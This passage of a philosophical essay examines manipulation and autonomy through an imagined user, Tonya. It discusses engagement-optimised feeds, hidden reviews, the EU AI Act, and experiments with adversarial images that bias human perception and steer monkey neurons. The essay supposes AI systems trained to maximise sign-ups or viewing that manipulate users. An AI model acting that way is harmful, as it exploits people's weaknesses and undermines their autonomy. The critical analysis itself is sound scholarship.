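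Klenk's account matters most for the argument. Two senders could give Tonya the same sound argument for different reasons. The first looked for reasons that bear on her choice and would have said nothing if there weren't any. The second tested millions of messages and chose this one because it produces the most signatures. On Klenk's account, only the second is manipulating her. An AI system trained purely to increase sign-ups would be a sender of the second kind.

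Tonya can't tell the two apart by reading the argument. She can protect herself by checking it, but this may not help much against a vastly better arguer. Suppose half of an arguer's arguments are sound. If she accepts 95 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones, an argument she accepts has about a 70 per cent chance of being sound. If the arguer is so skilled that she also accepts 90 per cent of the unsound ones, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Her agreement is then almost no evidence that the argument is sound, even though she uses her reason throughout.

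The argument's conclusion also matters. The company could give a sound argument that the subscription costs less than renting films one at a time, and leave out the complaints. It couldn't do the same with a sound argument that Tonya should sign, all things considered, because nothing it left out could make that conclusion false.

The encyclopedia also describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This is excessive but doesn't seem manipulative. If Tonya eventually signed just to make the messages stop, though, she would be giving in to nagging rather than being persuaded by the arguments.

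### Whether anyone has to intend it

Perhaps nobody at the company wanted Tonya to crave anything. The engineers asked for software that would increase viewing, and optimising for that led it to induce craving. Many philosophers think manipulation requires intention. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) repeats Marcia Baron's example of someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that people don't manipulate by accident.

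Jongepier and Klenk separate two versions of this requirement. On the general version, a manipulator must be able to form intentions. On the specific version, the manipulator must also have a particular intention, such as getting the victim to violate some norm of belief or emotion. If software can't form intentions, even on the general version the feed is at most a tool that a human manipulator might use.

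But people can apparently manipulate without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Joan isn't quite like the feed, because she may unconsciously want her relatives to feel guilty, and the software has no such wish.

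Klenk's Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) suggests asking instead whether the influence is accidental. A system that recommends videos to maximise watch time doesn't influence people by accident, even if nobody intended the particular effects. This distinguishes the system from a sunset that happens to make Tonya late for work.

Another approach starts with the person being influenced. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello could complain about how he came to believe that his wife was unfaithful even if the belief were true. Technology can create or enable injustices without having any intentions, so it can leave people manipulated. But this approach requires us to know which ways of influencing people are unjust before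 we can say who has been manipulated, and people disagree about that when it comes to a feed like Tonya's.

In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise two chapters that suggest further answers. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt treat the influence of systems that maximise engagement as an emergent effect, which nobody can trace to any one person's intentions. Pepp and colleagues suggest that we might talk as if machines manipulate people even if they don't literally do so.

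The most practical suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a system manipulates when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This places responsibility on someone who could have checked. The company may not have wanted Tonya to crave its clips, but it could have measured how many users were trying to stop watching and failing. For the pattern, intention affects only who is to blame, because a pattern found by blind search would control Tonya as completely as one that somebody had designed.

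### Whether there is a sharp line

The counterexamples may keep appearing because no definition of manipulation is possible. Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose cases resemble one another without all sharing any one set of features. Its central idea is the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more an influence gets into someone's head, exploits their weaknesses, conceals how it works, has effects they don't want or departs from what they would expect. An influence can have many or few of these features, and most come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

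Vague concepts can still be useful. Jongepier and Klenk quote a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly when a hill becomes one. A more serious objection is that Cohen's concept includes too much. He counts soothing a nervous guest by non-rational means as manipulation, and he argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no feature that makes manipulation wrong is present in every case. Yet people normally use the word as a criticism.

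The table applies the main accounts to Tonya's four cases. Some entries are debatable because these philosophers weren't writing about patterns that move people's hands.

| Manipulation as ... | The pattern | The feed | The reviews | The argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing of reason | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | If she is unaware of it | If she is unaware of the tuning | Yes | No |
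| Failure to track reasons | Yes, as an extreme case | Yes | Yes | Only if its soundness didn't matter to the arguer |
| Agency turned against itself | No | If she responds badly to her reasons | Yes | No |
| An induced mistake | No | If she acts against her own judgement | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | Perhaps, if craving makes refusal painful | No | Only if it becomes nagging |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the arguer would have used anything that worked |
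| A cluster of features | Yes, on most features | To a large degree | To some degree | Hardly |

The literal account fits only the pattern. Renzo's account and the Mistake Account fit everyday manipulation much better, but they exclude the pattern because Tonya makes no choice that it could distort. They would include it if it worked by giving her a false belief, but then it would be an unusually effective trick rather than an override. Gorin's and Klenk's wordings include the pattern, but they also include far milder influences, such as the lullaby, which is manipulation on Klenk's definition.

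There is no sharp line between persuasion and manipulation, but there can still be one between persuasion and override. One way to find it is to change the stakes. Suppose signing the form would also mean that Tonya lost her house. She would reject the argument, because its conclusion would now be false. Ten good reviews wouldn't be enough to make her sign, and a craving for video clips probably wouldn't be either. The pattern would still make her sign. It differs in kind from the other influences because no reason she has can affect the result.

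It is doubtful that signature would even be Tonya's own act. Buckareff (2025) argues that direct manipulation, in which one person produces another's decision from outside, undermines intentional agency. Everyday manipulation is different, and its victims can even remain fully autonomous, according to *Autonomy and online manipulation*.

The feed could gradually come close to overriding Tonya's agency. If she came to crave the next clip so strongly that she would give up her job for it, then her friends and finally her house, fewer and fewer reasons would make a difference to her. How close the feed came to an override would depend on how easily she could still refuse. The reviews and the argument wouldn't approach an override in this way, however much the company improved them, because they work only by changing what she thinks she has reason to do.

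### How European law words the line

Lawmakers may need to define manipulation before philosophers agree on a definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation if it picks out the kinds that governments should regulate. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead people to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

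The Act doesn't define manipulation. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" to include techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. A system that picked up such techniques during training can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to use them.

If Tonya could see the pattern, it wouldn't be subliminal. But the Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of and still can't control or resist, which describes an override well. The condition about decisions fits an override less well, because its wording suits distorted decisions, and the pattern makes Tonya sign without deciding to. A court would still be unlikely to let the company off for that reason.

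The main question about the feed would be whether it causes significant harm. An unwanted subscription probably doesn't qualify, but months of lost sleep or serious debt might, and the preamble covers harm that builds up over time. If an AI system chose the reviews, the selection might count as a deceptive technique, though the harm would be small. The EU's older consumer law, which prohibits misleading omissions, suits that case better.

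The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, and a sound argument that the company presents openly is about as clear an example as possible. The argument would remain lawful even if Tonya would have accepted an unsound one from the same system just as readily.

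## What theories of autonomy say about an overridden person

Theories of *autonomy*, or self-government, try to explain when an act such as Tonya's signature is really her own. The basic idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, is that autonomous people act on considerations and desires that are not simply imposed on them from outside. The theories differ on what makes a desire someone's own.

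People who are autonomous in general don't always act autonomously. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, count an action as autonomous if the person does it intentionally, understands it well enough, is sufficiently free of controlling influences and is able to decide in the light of their own values. Most adults sometimes fall short of this, for example when they are furious or heavily drugged. If the pattern simply moved Tonya's hand, she wouldn't be signing intentionally, and every theory would agree that the act wasn't autonomous. But a stimulus might instead make her want to sign, and the theories disagree about whether that act would be autonomous.

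### Movements and intentions evoked by electrodes

Surgeons have produced both kinds of effect by stimulating the brain directly. Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake, and touched the surface of the brain with an electrode to find out what each part did. When he stimulated the area that controls movement, a patient's hand would move. Patients disowned these movements, telling him, "I didn't do that. You did." Penfield once challenged a patient to keep his hand still during the stimulation, and the patient struggled to hold it down with his other hand. The electrode had overridden his control of one hand, but he could still use the rest of his agency to resist.

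Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. At some points in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, the current made patients feel a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. A stronger current made them believe that they had moved, although their muscles had shown no activity. Stimulation further forward, in the premotor cortex, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

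So a person can feel they made a movement that never happened, and their body can move without their noticing. In 1969 José Delgado described a patient who turned his head and body whenever a current reached a certain point in his brain. The patient thought he was doing this spontaneously and always had a reason, such as looking for his slippers. Delgado couldn't tell whether the man was inventing reasons for the movement or responding to something the current had made him imagine. Either way, we couldn't establish whether signing was Tonya's own decision by asking her if it felt like one.

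Even with electrodes inside the skull, these surgeons evoked only simple movements or the wish to make them. Penfield concluded that stimulating the cortex could not make a patient believe or decide anything. Still, the experiments suggest three ways the company's pattern might work. A *hand pattern* would move Tonya's hand, as Penfield's electrode moved his patients' hands. An *urge pattern* would give her a sudden, overwhelming wish to sign, and she would rather not have that wish. A *conversion pattern* would make her want to sign and be glad that she wanted to.

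### Whether the person endorses the motive

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. He always takes the drug, and can truthfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him. A willing addict has an equally strong craving but is happy to act on it. In Frankfurt's view he takes the drug freely, even though he could not have resisted the craving.

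Theories like this are called *hierarchical* because they rank desires about desires above ordinary ones. They explain well what would be wrong with the urge pattern, which would put Tonya in the position of the unwilling addict. On these theories, her craving for the feed's next clip isn't fully hers if she wishes she could stop craving it, but it is if she knows she is hooked and doesn't mind. Whether she is swayed by the reviews or the argument, she acts on a wish she endorses, the wish for good entertainment. A hierarchical theory therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the reviews, even though the company has misled her.

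The conversion pattern is a much harder case for these theories. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines neuroscientists who control a man called Jones through a chip in his brain. They give him a desire to rob a shop. They have read Frankfurt and want Jones to rob it freely, so they also make him want to have that desire. On Frankfurt's theory, Jones then robs the shop freely. By the same reasoning, the company could turn a violation of Tonya's autonomy into a free choice by taking over more of her mind.

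Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. Blumenthal-Barby's *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012) quotes him as writing in 2002 that circumstances beyond our control inevitably shape us, and that it is irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or other people's designs. His position is consistent, but it makes his theory a poor guide to the most complete kind of takeover. It also isn't clear why a desire about a desire should have special authority. It is still a desire, and Tonya might have picked it up from her friends as thoughtlessly as she picked up the first one.

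Gerald Dworkin, who also made endorsement central to autonomy, added a condition called *procedural independence*: the endorsement must not come from influences that subvert a person's ability to reflect, such as hypnotic suggestion. This condition rules out the conversion pattern. But applying it requires distinguishing influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it, since a good teacher and a cult leader may both change what people want to want.

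### How the motive arose

On a *historical* theory, the way someone came to have a motive is part of what makes it theirs. According to John Christman, a desire is roughly a person's own if they didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it, and if nothing prevented them from reflecting on it. In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman (2025) sets a high bar for what counts as preventing reflection. He mentions factors that "effectively prevent reflection altogether", and thinks it unclear that typical victims of oppression face them. A stimulus that converted Tonya in seconds would probably prevent reflection in this sense.

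The reviews now look worse, because Tonya would probably reject the process that led her to sign if she found out that the company had hidden sixty complaints. She would not object in this way to the sound argument. For the feed, the answer may depend on how somebody describes it. Both descriptions may be true, but "the software learned what you enjoy" sounds acceptable and "the software tried clips on you until you couldn't stop" does not.

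Blumenthal-Barby raises this problem with a surgeon who tells a patient the chance of surviving an operation instead of the chance of dying. The patient may object if she hears that the surgeon chose those words to get her consent, but approve if she hears that the surgeon didn't want to frighten her and thought the operation would suit her values. Blumenthal-Barby suggests asking whether the person is satisfied with the process as a whole. This helps, but people can disagree about what the whole process includes.

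Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth is the strongest case for considering how a person acquired her values. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. Afterwards the two women think alike, and Beth endorses her new values as sincerely as Ann endorses hers. Mele argues that Beth isn't autonomous with respect to those values, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and she can't in practice get rid of them.

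This seems right the morning after, but it is less clear after twenty years, when Beth may have tested her values against experience and revised some of them. The earlier Beth's judgement can't settle the matter either, since people often come to value changes they would once have rejected, such as becoming a parent. A historical theory must therefore explain how a person can make an imposed value their own.

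Beth, like anyone whose baseline has changed, isn't being overridden when she stays late at the library. She weighs reasons and acts on her decision, but someone else chose her values. If a stimulus changed Tonya's values in the same way, she would defend her subscription against friends who tried to talk her out of it.

### Whether different reasons would have changed the outcome

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask how the process that led someone to act would have responded to other reasons. They call this process a *mechanism*, which might be ordinary deliberation or a reflex. In their account, an action is under the person's control if the mechanism is *reasons-responsive*, which requires two abilities. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. These reasons must form an understandable pattern that is also, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "at least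 minimally grounded in reality". *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises.

Fischer and Ravizza set a lower standard for reactivity. It requires only that, in some possible situation, the same mechanism would lead the person to act differently because they had a good enough reason to. Mele objected with the example of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door and would run out only if the house were on fire. That makes him reactive, but it would be strange to say that he has much control over staying in. Tonya would pass the same test if her feed left her able to stop only in an emergency. The standard works better if we ask how strong a reason the person would need to act differently, so that control becomes a matter of degree.

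If we keep the actual mechanism fixed, the company can be certain of Tonya's signature without overriding her. Suppose it gives her the sound argument but has a hand pattern ready to flash on her screen if she refuses. She accepts the argument and signs, so the company never uses the pattern. She couldn't have avoided signing, yet she signed because of the argument, through a process that would have led her to refuse if the reasons had been bad. Frankfurt used cases with this structure to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have done otherwise.

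On this theory, the hand pattern plainly takes away Tonya's control, and so does an urge pattern that no reason could overcome. The reviews leave her control intact, since she would have reacted to the complaints if she had seen them, though her ignorance may excuse a bad decision. The conversion pattern might also leave her able to respond to reasons. But Fischer and Ravizza also require people to own the mechanism they act from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, this involves seeing themselves as agents and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. A way of deciding that someone else installed a minute ago wouldn't yet be Tonya's in this sense.

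The same notes raise the doubt that theories of this kind may confuse governing oneself with having control over one's life. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends a stronger view, on which autonomy consists in responding to genuine reasons and values, so it matters whether the person's own standards are good. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts this kind of approach with one on which any values are compatible with autonomy, as long as people accept them on their own. The stronger view would condemn the conversion pattern if the subscription was bad for Tonya. But it risks treating people with foolish or unusual values as if somebody had taken them over.

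### How hard it would be to refuse

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp developed a more practical test for medical consent in a 1986 book. They put influences on a scale from completely controlling (coercion) to completely noncontrolling (persuasion), with manipulation covering a wide range in between. Whether a manipulated person's decision is still autonomous depends on how easily they could resist the manipulation and how much it interferes with their understanding. People differ in what they can resist, so for public policy Faden and Beauchamp use the likely reaction of an average or reasonable person.

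Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, complain that this gives no criterion for when manipulation becomes substantially controlling. They suggest borrowing one from duress. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint has no reasonable alternative, so we don't hold him responsible. A woman who gives money to a Hare Krishna member because he has just handed her a flower may regret it, but she could have walked on. By this standard, the feed would control Tonya only once stopping became so unpleasant that nobody could reasonably expect it of her.

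Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, worked out the idea of easy resistance in more detail. A *nudge* is a small change to how a choice is presented, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a canteen, that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. For Saghai, an influence is a nudge only if people could effortlessly resist it when they didn't want to go along. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from giving in, and the influence must not undermine either ability. Tiredness, stress, time pressure and distraction can also undermine these abilities. Saghai calls influences that work like nudges but are harder to resist *behavioural prods*.

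Saghai's example of an influence that people can resist, but not easily, is a television advert in which a dull voice reads out a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Deception can also make resistance harder. In one study, researchers told participants that the research was about food and personality, then gave them a false memory of having loved asparagus as children. The participants had no reason to be on their guard, and the false memory made them like asparagus more. By this standard, the hidden complaints would make the reviews a prod.

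Blumenthal-Barby objects that resistibility misses the point when people don't know that anyone is influencing them, because the strength of a hidden influence isn't mainly what troubles us about it. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people can resist an influence without being able to notice it. In their example, Jacob's employer secretly puts unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and takes that, without knowing that anyone has arranged the shelves.

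In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), Saghai had already allowed that people may recognise a conflict with their goals through unconscious processes. Jacob's settled habits take the place of noticing. Someone with firm habits might likewise carry on as usual when exposed to an optimised stimulus, without ever learning what it was meant to make them do.

A more serious problem is that an influence can change what people want. Saghai's test is whether Tonya could easily refuse if she didn't want to sign. Wertheimer, in *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, imagines a man who ignores his diabetes until someone tells him that it can cause impotence, after which he wants to exercise. It is unclear whether the warning controlled him, because he no longer wants to resist it. The same problem arises with the conversion pattern, which leaves Tonya able to refuse if she wants to but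 ensures that she won't want to. Saghai recognises a related limit, that the test doesn't apply to people who had no relevant preferences beforehand.

The table shows when each theory would count the signature as Tonya's own.

| Theory | Hand pattern | Conversion pattern | Feed | Reviews | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | No | Yes | If she is content with her craving | Yes | Yes |
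| History (Christman, Mele) | No | No | If she wouldn't reject how the craving arose | No, if she would reject the selection | Yes |
| Reasons-responsiveness (Fischer and Ravizza) | No | Not until the new way of deciding is her own | Yes, unless hardly any reason could stop her | Yes | Yes |
| Easy resistance (Saghai) | No | The test doesn't settle it | If she could stop without much effort | No | Yes |

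The theories agree about the hand pattern and the argument. They disagree about the conversion pattern because it leaves Tonya able to choose but changes the values she uses when choosing.

### Why a reliable influence needn't be an override

It is tempting to infer from all this that the more reliably an influence works, the more it violates a person's autonomy. A simple proof shows why this is wrong. Any odd number is one more than an even number, so two odd numbers have the form $2a+1$ and $2b+1$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Their sum is

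$$(2a+1)+(2b+1) = 2(a+b+1),$$

which is even. Almost everyone who follows these steps accepts the conclusion, and they can't easily make themselves doubt it afterwards. If reliability were the mark of an override, this would be one of the most powerful overrides ever found.

Suppose someone claims that the sum of three odd numbers is also even. The same method gives $2(a+b+c+1)+1$, which is odd, so anyone who understood the first proof will reject the claim. The proof loses its power to convince when the reasoning is bad. Saghai similarly says that "irresistible" arguments are irresistible because the reasons are so good, and that the person giving the argument isn't exerting a pressure nobody could withstand.

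Two numbers can express the difference. Let $g$ be the share of people who go along with an influence when they have good reason to, and $b$ the share who go along when they can see that they have good reason not to. Reliability is $g$, while $g-b$ measures how much people's reasons matter. The proof might have a $g$ of 99 per cent and a $b$ of 1 per cent. A perfect hand pattern would score 100 per cent on both. If a weak pattern were shown to people who would otherwise never sign, and it worked on one in ten, it would score 10 per cent on both. It would be far less reliable than the proof but would still override the people it worked on.

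Reliable offers work in the same way as reliable arguments. DeGrazia and Millum give the example of someone who promises to pay for a child's otherwise unaffordable chemotherapy. Almost any parent would agree to whatever this person proposed, whereas a threat to spill water on someone's shoes would probably make them laugh. Wertheimer concludes that freedom depends on the mechanism of an influence, not on how much control it exerts. He asks whether an influence could be "both easily resistible and yet rarely resisted". It could, if people could refuse without effort but nearly always had good reason to accept.

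The definition of $b$ includes the phrase "can see" to account for deception. The saver who trusts a fake bank has bad reasons without knowing it, so the con artist has made her reasoning unreliable, but it still affects what she does.

A mother may refuse to abandon her child for any amount of money, but we wouldn't say that her agency had been overridden, because she is responding to a reason, the child's welfare. If leaving the child with a surgeon for the afternoon were the only way to save its life, she would do it. The victim of a hand pattern has no such reason. Testing for an override therefore requires a wide range of reasons, including ones connected with whatever the person cares about most.

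An impression can persist after a person knows it is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after someone has measured them. But a carpenter who knows about the illusion and is working from the drawing will cut two equal pieces of wood. An optimised image could similarly have a persistent effect on how things look without controlling what the person does, and so without overriding their agency.

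### Whether manipulation leaves choice intact

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation threatens autonomy much less than most philosophers suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues first that manipulators leave their victims able to choose, and usually depend on that ability because their plans work only if the victim makes a particular choice. Her second argument is that autonomous people wouldn't reject every manipulative influence. Falling in love, for instance, often involves a good deal of manipulation that both people welcome.

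Buss supports the first part by pointing out that the past and the outside world influence everything we do, yet we still call ourselves self-governing. Ignorance doesn't prevent self-government either. Blumenthal-Barby mentions a similar example from James Stacey Taylor about the English explorer Martin Frobisher, who made voyages to collect what he thought was gold but was actually fool's gold. Frobisher was mistaken, but he wasn't under anyone else's control.

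One reply is that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's aims, which false beliefs interfere with. Blumenthal-Barby offers another. A patient might not know the risks of an operation because it is so new that nobody does, or because her doctor has hidden them to get her to agree. She is equally ignorant in both cases, but in the second the doctor has imposed his will on hers. Blumenthal-Barby also doubts that people who welcome manipulation in love would welcome it elsewhere. She wouldn't mind if her husband's charm got her to take out the rubbish, but she might object if her doctor's charm got her to take a drug. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, likewise reject Buss's view that autonomy doesn't help to explain why deception is wrong.

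The doctor example is persuasive and applies directly to the reviews. Even if Buss is right about everyday manipulation, her argument doesn't show that the hand pattern is compatible with autonomy, because that pattern doesn't depend on Tonya choosing anything. The conversion pattern is a bigger problem for Buss, because a converted Tonya still makes a choice. If that isn't enough for self-government, autonomy must require more than the ability to choose.

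### Whether outside causes remove agency by themselves

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a much more general conclusion. He gives four versions of how a man called Plum comes to murder someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly produce Plum's selfish reasoning as he deliberates. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

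Pereboom stipulates that Plum always endorses his motives and could respond to different reasons. Most readers think Plum isn't responsible in the version with direct control. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each version and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the version set in an ordinary deterministic universe either.

*Compatibilists*, who think we can have free will even if determinism is true, have two main replies. Todd describes a "soft-line" reply, on which the manipulated person fails to meet some condition for freedom. For instance, if the neuroscientists produce each step of Plum's reasoning, he may no longer be using his own ability to respond to reasons. On a "hard-line" reply, the manipulated person is free and responsible, however surprising that seems. Todd thinks compatibilists will need the hard-line reply for at least some cases, because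 someone could always describe a manipulated person who meets all their conditions. They could avoid this only by holding that causes set up by another agent undermine freedom in a way that natural causes don't.

The question of overrides doesn't depend on who is right. Pereboom's conclusion is about whether people deserve blame, and Plum still deliberates and acts on his decision. If determinism is true, the past fixed both Tonya's response to the sound argument and her response to the hand pattern, so outside causation can't distinguish them. The difference is that the argument affected her through her ability to assess reasons and the hand pattern didn't.

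It may still matter whether another agent is behind the causes, because an agent can adapt to resistance. A storm can keep someone at home, but it doesn't respond to what they do. A person or an AI system that wants them to stay in can watch them and try something else whenever they find a way around the last attempt, so they have to keep resisting for longer than they would against a storm.

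## Experiments with images optimised to mislead

Philosophers can imagine a pattern that moves Tonya's hand, but only an experiment could show that one exists. In the closest experiments so far, researchers show people pictures optimised to fool artificial neural networks. In nearly all of these experiments participants are asked what they see, and in none are they asked to do something they would rather not do.

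### From a glimpse to a long look

In the first careful test, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a burst of random patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers had altered some of the photographs so that a set of ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, or a dog for a cat. As a control, they added the same alteration upside down, which spoils a picture about as much but has almost no effect on networks.

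Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the answer that the alteration favoured more often than chance, so the alteration had done more than blur the picture. But this bias was clear only when they answered quickly, and people who could take as long as they liked generally weren't fooled.

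*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) is the study that Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, described in his talk. In a brief-glimpse experiment like the earlier one, people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on altered pictures than on controls. Three further experiments, each with about 390 people, removed the time limit and showed two versions of one picture side by side until the participant chose between them. The strictest included the cat-and-truck comparison from the talk, and in some rounds participants instead chose which version looked more like a truck.

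When the alteration changed no pixel by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255, people's choices followed it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations followed them 85.3 per cent of the time. If the alteration determined some choices and the rest were guesses, it determined about 4 per cent of the people's choices and 71 per cent of the network's. Each choice by a person carried about a thousandth of a bit, so an influencer would need roughly 900 choices to convey one yes-or-no instruction.

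Larger alterations had larger effects. But when people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even with alterations of 16 levels. The bias appeared when the picture gave them no reason to prefer either answer.

### Networks that are harder to fool

Developers can make a network more robust by including adversarial examples in its training, which teaches it to give the right answer despite them. Perhaps surprisingly, this also makes the network a much better tool for misleading people.

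In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine kinds of animal. When the researchers used a robust network to alter pictures only to disrupt recognition, about 90 per cent of answers no longer named the original animal. When they altered pictures to steer people towards a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. By the same coin-toss reasoning, the alteration settled about 55 per cent of answers, and each picture conveyed about one bit. Showing the disrupted pictures for as long as 0.8 seconds made little difference.

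Gaziv and colleagues used bigger alterations than the smallest ones in the 2023 side-by-side experiments. They measured an alteration by its overall length and set a limit of 30. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. Changing every pixel of a picture that size by 2 levels gives a length of about 3, and changing every pixel by 16 levels gives about 24. Size can't be the whole explanation, because alterations from an ordinary network, held to the same limit, didn't steer people towards the chosen animal at all, and neither did blending in a photograph of that animal.

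It is debatable whether people who answered "bird" were mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues had worried that an alteration might turn a picture into a real example of another category, so they kept theirs small enough that an unhurried viewer would still name the original object. The stronger alterations, made with a robust network, may in effect add a faint drawing of a bird over the dog. If so, the viewer is reading the picture much as anyone would, which is what the sceptic under "Trojan Sky" expected of pictures that work on people.

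### Steering neurons in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys show more directly how much a picture can control neural activity. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a network as a model of the monkey's visual system and designed pictures to excite chosen groups of neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing. The pictures made those neurons fire more than they naturally do. In the same year, Carlos Ponce and colleagues used the neurons' own firing, rather than a model of them, to choose which of an image generator's pictures to keep and recombine. After many rounds, the pictures excited the neurons more than photographs did.

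More recent work has achieved finer control with pictures that look almost normal. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. On the first day they measured the responses of about ten sites to thousands of photographs. Overnight they fitted a model to those responses and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed the next day. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second, depending on the photograph, but averaged 514 with the altered ones, while the firing of its neighbours hardly changed.

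This is the most precise control of a brain through the eyes that anyone has demonstrated, but the experiments also show that it would be hard to use. When the researchers used their model to look for a single alteration that would work on any photograph, it predicted an average effect of zero, so they had to compute a new alteration for each picture. People move their eyes several times a second, and a poster couldn't change to match each new view. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that fast augmented-reality glasses might.

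They also controlled only about ten sites in an area with some 10 million neurons, and didn't test what the monkeys perceived or did. They suggest that many different patterns of activity in this area may go with the same experience, because the alterations were so hard to see. A large effect on neurons may therefore make little difference to the animal. They also raise the opposite, still untested possibility that similar alterations might affect connected areas such as the amygdala, which is important for emotion, without disturbing what the animal sees.

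### Why better models produce stronger pictures

A model can predict a neuron's responses well and still control it poorly. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary network with a robust version of it. Both predicted a macaque's neural responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to design series of pictures meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing step by step. The correlation between the intended and actual steps averaged 0.86 with the robust network and 0.47 with the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

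Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation, which a toy example makes clearer. Suppose a neuron responds only to coarse shape, $x_1$, but a model has learned to predict its response as

$$\hat r = x_1 + 10x_2,$$

where $x_2$ is some fine detail that the neuron ignores. In natural photographs coarse shape varies a lot and this detail very little, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The mistake therefore adds an error of only about 0.1 to each prediction, and the model still accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the neuron's response.

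When someone uses the model to design a picture, the search puts nearly all of the permitted change into the fine detail, because the model gives detail ten times the weight of shape. The neuron's response rises by only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about a tenth, of what the best change of the same size would achieve. Optimising the picture therefore exposes an error in the model that ordinary photographs had not revealed.

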